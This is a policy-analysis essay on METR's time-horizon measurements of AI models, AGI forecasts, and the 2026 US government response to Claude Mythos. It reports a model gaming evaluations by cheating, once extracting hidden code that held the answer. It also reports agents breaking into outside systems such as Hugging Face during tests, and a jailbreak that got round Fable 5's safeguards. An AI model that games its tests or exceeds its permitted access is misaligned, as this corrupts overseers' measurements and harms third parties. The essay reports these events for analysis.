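METR tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.

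Next METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

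These are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for two hours. METR's human testers were new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Unlike most office work, the tasks have clear goals that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

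In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons double every four months, the interval for this one model spans almost 11 months of progress.

The next measurement was less reliable because the estimate depends on how METR scores attempts to cheat. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

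| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR, an outside tester, therefore relied partly on a forecast to judge a model it could not measure well. OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR reported that this requirement did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

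METR published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some work but were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

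### One year on from 16 hours

To extend the trend, we multiply today's horizon by 2 raised to the number of doublings. Starting from 16 hours, with a doubling time of D days, the horizon a year later is:

16 × 2^(365/D)

The answer depends heavily on D. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated D at 89 days for the period since 2024. Kokotajlo's own estimate in April was four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found about seven months for the period since 2019, which is close to 207 days. The table also shows the result if Mythos was really at one end of its interval.

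| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 146 hours | 275 hours | 944 hours |
| 4 months | 68 hours | 128 hours | 440 hours |
| 207 days | 29 hours | 54 hours | 187 hours |

The middle column runs from a little over one 40-hour week of work to almost seven. A minister who receives only "128 hours" won't know that defensible choices produce estimates from 29 to 944 hours.

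*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the time horizons are less reliable than their doubling time. After allowing for errors in the human times, it found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon shifts but the slope of the trend stays the same.

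Even a steady trend in AI time horizons could mislead forecasters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend that includes those years may overestimate the pace of later progress.

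Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are too tidy to show what AI can do in real research. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' actual tasks. In October 2026, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. That puts the 50 percent horizon below four hours, far short of 16 hours.

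Naam's claim about the level of AI performance is better supported than the one about its growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long, which implies that the task length they could handle doubled in less than seven months. Naam replies that growth was much slower at an 80 percent success rate, and an employer who can't check every result would care more about that figure.

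### 2027, 2032 or 2050?

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The median among the superforecasters it surveyed, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Metaculus users were in between.

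| Forecast | Milestone | Central date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 | |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
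| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different milestones. An AI company could replace its programmers years before AI outperforms nearly every lawyer and accountant. The institute's definition requires success in all such occupations, so slow progress in one delays the date. Metaculus's harder question includes a robotics test, assembling a model car, which the institute's definition leaves out.

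These forecasts also depend on conditions. The institute's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does arrive before 2100. If we treat the two medians as one person's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. An official who reads "experts expect AGI in 2050" would take it to mean an even chance. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though a government might decide to do so.

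The forecasters still disagree. The AI Futures writers give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. The institute's median expert gives a similar chance, about 40 percent, that AI will reach a less demanding milestone by 2050, more than two decades later.

Timing may explain some of this, because the institute ran its survey before METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent.

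They then tried several methods, which gave median dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods start from recent estimates of how much AI is speeding up research at one or two companies. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because the published report redacts some key findings, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who himself expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

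### Forecasts in testimony and official assessments

Legislators have been hearing AI forecasts for several years. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that extrapolating from existing systems suggested a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons. That period ended in July 2026, but it's hard to say whether he was right, partly because he spoke only of a risk. A trial of whether mid-2025 models helped beginners with laboratory work found no clear benefit, but it didn't test trained scientists.

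In February 2024 a House of Lords committee that had taken evidence on large language models was much calmer, concluding that existential risks were almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. The committee used the probability terms of British intelligence, although nobody has a track record of judging such risks.

Intelligence and security agencies tend to make narrower forecasts. ODNI's 2025 annual threat assessment judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment is about China's aims and gives no date for what AI itself will be able to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did give a date in May 2025, judging that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company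 that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. This is at least close to what the centre had thought unlikely, though on the British scale "unlikely" means a chance of about three in ten.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. This range probably reflects the disagreement among experts fairly, but the report gives no probabilities, so a finance ministry can't use it to set a budget.

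All these documents are evidence that forecasts reach policymakers. None of them identifies a decision that a forecast changed.

### The prediction market that intelligence agencies let lapse

US intelligence agencies have already tried to add systematic forecasts to their reports, and the attempt failed for reasons mostly unrelated to accuracy. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that before that attempt, Congress had stopped a Pentagon agency from opening a website where people could bet on assassinations and coups, partly because terrorists might profit from their own attacks.

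In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded with points instead of money. A contract might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. If it traded at 0.6 points, the implied chance of a test was about 60 percent. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. From 2010 to 2015 the agencies' research arm also funded a tournament in which teams polled members of the public and combined their answers. The winning team gave more weight to people with good records, and its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

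It is less certain whether the market beat ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. But the reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other analysts had to translate them into percentages. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, points out that these analysts had first given their own forecasts on the same questions. Their opinions may have affected how they read the reports.

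Even on the favorable view, hardly anyone used the prediction market's results. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then handed it back to the research arm, which did not see running a permanent system as its job. Funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about what hindered use of the forecasts. Fifteen mentioned bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for using the forecasts, analysts gained nothing by citing them, and some feared a record of their mistakes. Fourteen mentioned lack of interest, especially among policymakers. One argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Twelve thought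 that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two blamed the difficulty of using the system, and only two blamed its lack of transparency.

The interviewees mostly knew the projects well, so they may not be typical, and they were describing their perceptions. Still, many agreed that the remedy was for a senior official to ask to see the forecasts. One thought that putting a few in the President's Daily Brief would quickly interest other offices. Another also wanted the forecasters' reasons, because policymakers struggled to interpret a percentage alone. This may be why Vance read *AI 2027*, which tells a story, while the market's 190,000 forecasts went mostly unread.

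### Dates or thresholds

A government that doubts all these dates can tie its policy to measured capabilities, as several AI companies already do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated Sol and two smaller models in the same family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which required extra safeguards. It did not rate any of them High in self-improvement. A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in self-improvement in November. Under such a policy, officials don't have to decide whether 2027 or 2050 is right, and precautions take effect only when they are needed.

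But a threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. If a law required a license for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol needed one would have depended on how METR scored its cheating. Outsiders may also not know when a company's unreleased models cross a threshold. After reading her colleagues' November report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed another measure based on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. It doesn't depend on timing human experts, but an official can't use it to tell what a model could do to a power grid.

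Dates are better suited to anything that takes years to prepare, since a ministry can hire staff and negotiate with other governments before the danger is measurable. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown. If a forecast date is too late, the preparations won't be ready, and if it is too early, the officials who paid for them will find it harder to get money the next time. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

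Decision-makers who use a threshold still need a forecast when the response is slow. Suppose the energy minister in the Country X case needs two years to rebuild her control network, and her advisers think the old one will be unsafe once models can carry out attacks that take an expert 128 hours. If the length of attack that models can carry out doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years, so she must start when it reaches two hours. If it doubles every 207 days, it will grow about 11.5-fold, and she can wait until it reaches 11 hours. She could pay for the designs, which are cheap, at the two-hour mark and use the time before construction to find out which doubling time is right.

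## What did the US government do with the Mythos findings in 2026?

In June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order that made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before release. Until then his administration had opposed almost any rules for AI developers. The model's test results may not fully explain the change, because officials were also listening to Anthropic, to one another, and to executives who could get the president on the phone.

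### Warnings before the announcement

*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official as saying that the company briefed senior officials on all of Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before releasing it outside the company. According to Defense One (2026), those briefed included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Fortune (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had also privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

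About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chiefs on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms were on the call. A Wall Street Journal article, *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), describes an April call on which Vance worried about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. It also places Elon Musk, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, on the call. It is unclear whether the two articles describe the same call.

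On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks. Bessent has warned bank executives about the risks from Mythos.

US officials took these first steps before AISI published its tests, so the published results can't have prompted them. CAISI may have had its own results, but nobody has made them public. Ramkumar and colleagues report that a White House briefing helped to alarm Vance, but they don't identify who gave it. Officials were therefore most likely responding to Anthropic's own account of its model. The company was suing the government at the time, which gave officials a reason to dismiss its warnings as marketing, but they seem to have believed them anyway. Vance had also read *AI 2027* the year before, so he may have needed less persuading than most.

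### The argument over who could have Mythos

On 17 April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed Mythos with officials at the White House. He met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, that month. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration wanted wider access to the model. It had earlier ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products during the dispute over military uses. Officials' beliefs about what Mythos could do best explain the change of tone, since little else about the dispute had changed.

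Officials were less keen on others having access to Mythos. Anthropic had given it to 12 launch partners and then about 40 more organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. By early May the administration had asked Anthropic to hold off on adding more companies that run critical infrastructure. Some weeks later officials approved a list of 111 organizations, many abroad. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

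It is reasonable to worry that giving more organizations access to Mythos makes misuse more likely. Suppose each organization has a 0.5 percent chance of letting an attacker use the model. The chance that at least one does so is 22 percent with 50 organizations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 55 percent with 160. But an organization without access has to find its flaws some other way, and may have little time to do so. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in April that Mythos was not a "special model" (Fortune, 2026), and by early May OpenAI was previewing a model that it said could do similar things. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people.

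Hacking scores could not settle this question, because the answer depends on how well each partner guards the model and how soon attackers get an equivalent. Office politics also played a part. Cairncross led the response, and Ramkumar and colleagues report that his efforts to control access to Mythos frustrated other officials who wanted a say.

### The draft order and the telephone calls

In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the review the White House was considering to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, said that approach would upend Trump's AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, said Mythos was not the existential threat people were treating it as, provided companies used such tools to improve their defenses. Steve Bannon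 and more than 60 allies, from the other wing of Trump's coalition, asked him to make testing mandatory. The disagreement was mainly about what the government should do, and more test results would probably not have resolved it.

The leaked draft was milder than either side's rhetoric suggested. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that most of it concerned the government's own computer systems. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily show the government a model up to 90 days before release, and a licensing requirement was expressly ruled out.

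Trump was due to sign on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives beside him. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air.

Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and Sacks all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein mainly credit Sacks, citing an official who said that Sacks called on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Both accounts could be true if all three men spoke to Trump and Sacks had the most influence. But an official who had worked on the order might find it convenient to blame a single outsider.

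Trump said he disliked certain aspects of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. An Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation", which would mean the callers were telling him what he already thought.

The calls are still the clearest case in the episode of someone changing a decision. The White House had already set a time and invited guests, so we know roughly what would have happened without the calls. No new finding about Mythos is known to have arrived that morning. The change came when it did because the callers had personal access to Trump, whose existing views made him receptive.

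### What Trump signed

Drafting resumed quickly after the cancelled ceremony on 21 May. An index of withheld government records lists a 24 May draft of an AI security order. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It kept the leaked draft's title, classified benchmark and ban on licensing, but shortened the 90-day period to 30 days.

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps:

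1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

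The 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to those partners, which may be before the public release. If a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government can have it from 2 August, about 60 days before the public does.

Shortening the window also makes the work more manageable. Chilson had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at once if each review took the full 90 days, but only two if each took 30. The opponents' complaint about delay therefore had some substance.

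The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into networks might never reach the threshold. The order also gives the decision to the NSA, which has the expertise but also breaks into foreign networks and so has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws.

We can judge whether the Mythos findings produced the order by comparing it with the administration's earlier position, as we could with Carter's promised withdrawal from South Korea. Vance had warned against overregulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the White House had dismantled Biden's plans for reviewing models. Without Mythos, an order in June seems unlikely, though one might have come later in the year anyway, once OpenAI's similar model arrived. The findings don't explain why the review was voluntary or why the window was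 30 days rather than 90. The people who objected had more influence on those terms.

### Why CAISI went quiet

Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, although the center was already testing unreleased models. The week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing while they carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. They had also made the center take down its May announcement of its three newest testing agreements. A national security memo that the White House published at about the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

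Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model evaluation. They were annoyed because they thought the order had asked a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers, probably because it preferred testers it knew to security agencies that might delay its releases.

Competition between offices fits the evidence better than anything in the test results, and nobody has said publicly that an earlier CAISI report did any harm. The innocent explanation, that officials wanted to decide what to classify before anyone published more scores, doesn't fit the timing well. The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, but in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research, although the center's website lists the GLM-5.2 assessment.

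### Export controls in an afternoon

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Andy Jassy of Amazon called Bessent on 11 June about the way around its safeguards. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived just after 5 p.m., required government approval before any foreigner, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or the unrestricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

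This time a technical finding reached a cabinet member, and the government acted within a day or so. But the finding did not establish whether other models could produce the same results. Anthropic said the trick was simple and that people could get the same results from other available models. If so, removing Fable would hardly have slowed an attacker. Government testers could have checked by trying the same requests on competitors' models, but if they did, nobody has published the results. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, was briefed on what the model could do, but that the center's work appears to have had little influence.

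Jassy's call also came when parts of the government were already wary of Anthropic. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to the Post. It had its own experience with Mythos, which had found flaws in classified systems, and the quarrel over the Glasswing list had damaged its trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon dispute had left the company with few allies close to the president. It is hard to say which of these factors was decisive, but if Anthropic had been in better standing, the same report might well have led to only a few days of repairs.

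The letter came ten days after Trump signed an order promising no licensing. It did not formally contradict the order, because the promise covers only section 3 and Lutnick relied on export-control law. In practice, though, Anthropic now needed a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a government without a settled process would overreach when a threat appeared, and this happened less than three weeks later. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly negotiating the models' return and a joint method for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which they had lacked on 12 June.

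### Seven pages that nobody may read

On 4 August, White House staff presented the finished framework to technology companies. According to Semafor, they said the White House wouldn't publish it, and officials planned a public event that month to promote it. Axios obtained an outline from people briefed on the meetings (*Scoop*, 2026).

| | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June | Framework, as Axios reported it |
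|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30-day review, with secure storage and logs of who uses the model |
| Models covered | Those above a classified NSA threshold | Those above a threshold that the NSA's director sets | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, with neither clearly defined |
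| Who reviews | NSA leads the benchmarking | NSA's director decides, after consulting others | Officials from several offices |
| Licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Participation is voluntary |

The framework leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. That is a large gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools from attackers. One reason may be that the most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA. Nvidia staff attended the meetings, and the company's chief executive, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports those contacts but not what anyone asked for.

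Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections for a related program, GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse for software flaws, apparently the one the June order called for.

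The answer came on 30 October, and it was no. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement over the request in September. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but had to supply an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarizes it:

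- The framework is seven pages long and bears the date 31 July.
- The only record the government cites on its legal authority is the draft order of 24 May.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying trusted partners cleared to see a model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The dates of those messages suggest that officials were clearing customers for access more than a month before they finished the framework. The government says it compiled the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to Cairncross's office. So the review covers who may buy a product as well as how well the product hacks. The index doesn't give any test results or show whether one ever led officials to refuse a customer.

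### Should the results be secret?

The strongest argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers who know the tasks can train a model on them, and its score will then stop measuring its ability. When a model finds a flaw in real software, publishing it before the owner has a fix would help attackers. Companies may also share more with the government, including versions of their models without safeguards, if they trust it to keep quiet. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson told reporters that the government need not "broadcast" even unclassified material.

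None of this is a good reason to hide the rules. Because the review is voluntary, a developer who wants to avoid it can decline to apply and doesn't need to aim just below a known threshold. The secrecy also discourages participation, since firms outside the August meetings may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models count or who the trusted partners are.

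Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether a partner was rejected as a security risk or for its ties to a company the administration dislikes. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026), writing for the organization that is suing, argues that an administration with a record of punishing AI companies shouldn't be trusted blindly. The courts may not be much of a check either. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic, finding that the defense secretary had stayed within his authority. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

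Mistakes are also harder to correct when an evaluation isn't public. When British officials described AISI's results in two different ways, anyone could look up the evaluation and check what the testers had found. If someone at the White House describes "three attempts in ten, with no defenders" as "it can take over any network", few people could correct the claim, and they may work for the person who made it.

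Companies can still reveal some results themselves. CBS News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Readers can't tell from that word what the reviewers found. If companies with good reviews tend to announce them, readers may also start to treat silence as a bad sign, which would be unfair to a small company that was never invited.

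As a compromise, the US government could follow AISI, which publishes success rates and test conditions but withholds the most dangerous tasks. It could release the seven pages, the names of the participants and a sentence or two on each model, and still classify the benchmark and any unpatched flaws. Companies would be somewhat less candid with the government as a result, though no one knows how much less.

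### The Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Later that month, Trump hosted the companies' leaders, who agreed to voluntary internal controls and outside audits. He also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

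Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the force's reported charter. Clayton has three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks, whose call helped stop the May signing, is an outside participant. The force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

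Test results played at most an indirect part in this. The incidents, which were in the news, showed what AI agents could do outside a planned experiment. The intelligence agencies' ambitions also mattered. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies had been seeking a bigger role in evaluating models. Putting their director in charge gives the force access to classified findings, but it also puts assessment and policy under one person. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

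Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The force had 120 days to deliver its first report to Trump. If that period began with his announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The White House had confirmed by 8 November that he had formally established the force, and counting from that date would make the report due in early March. Either way, it was not yet due in December 2026. CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing these models for the US government, had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press.
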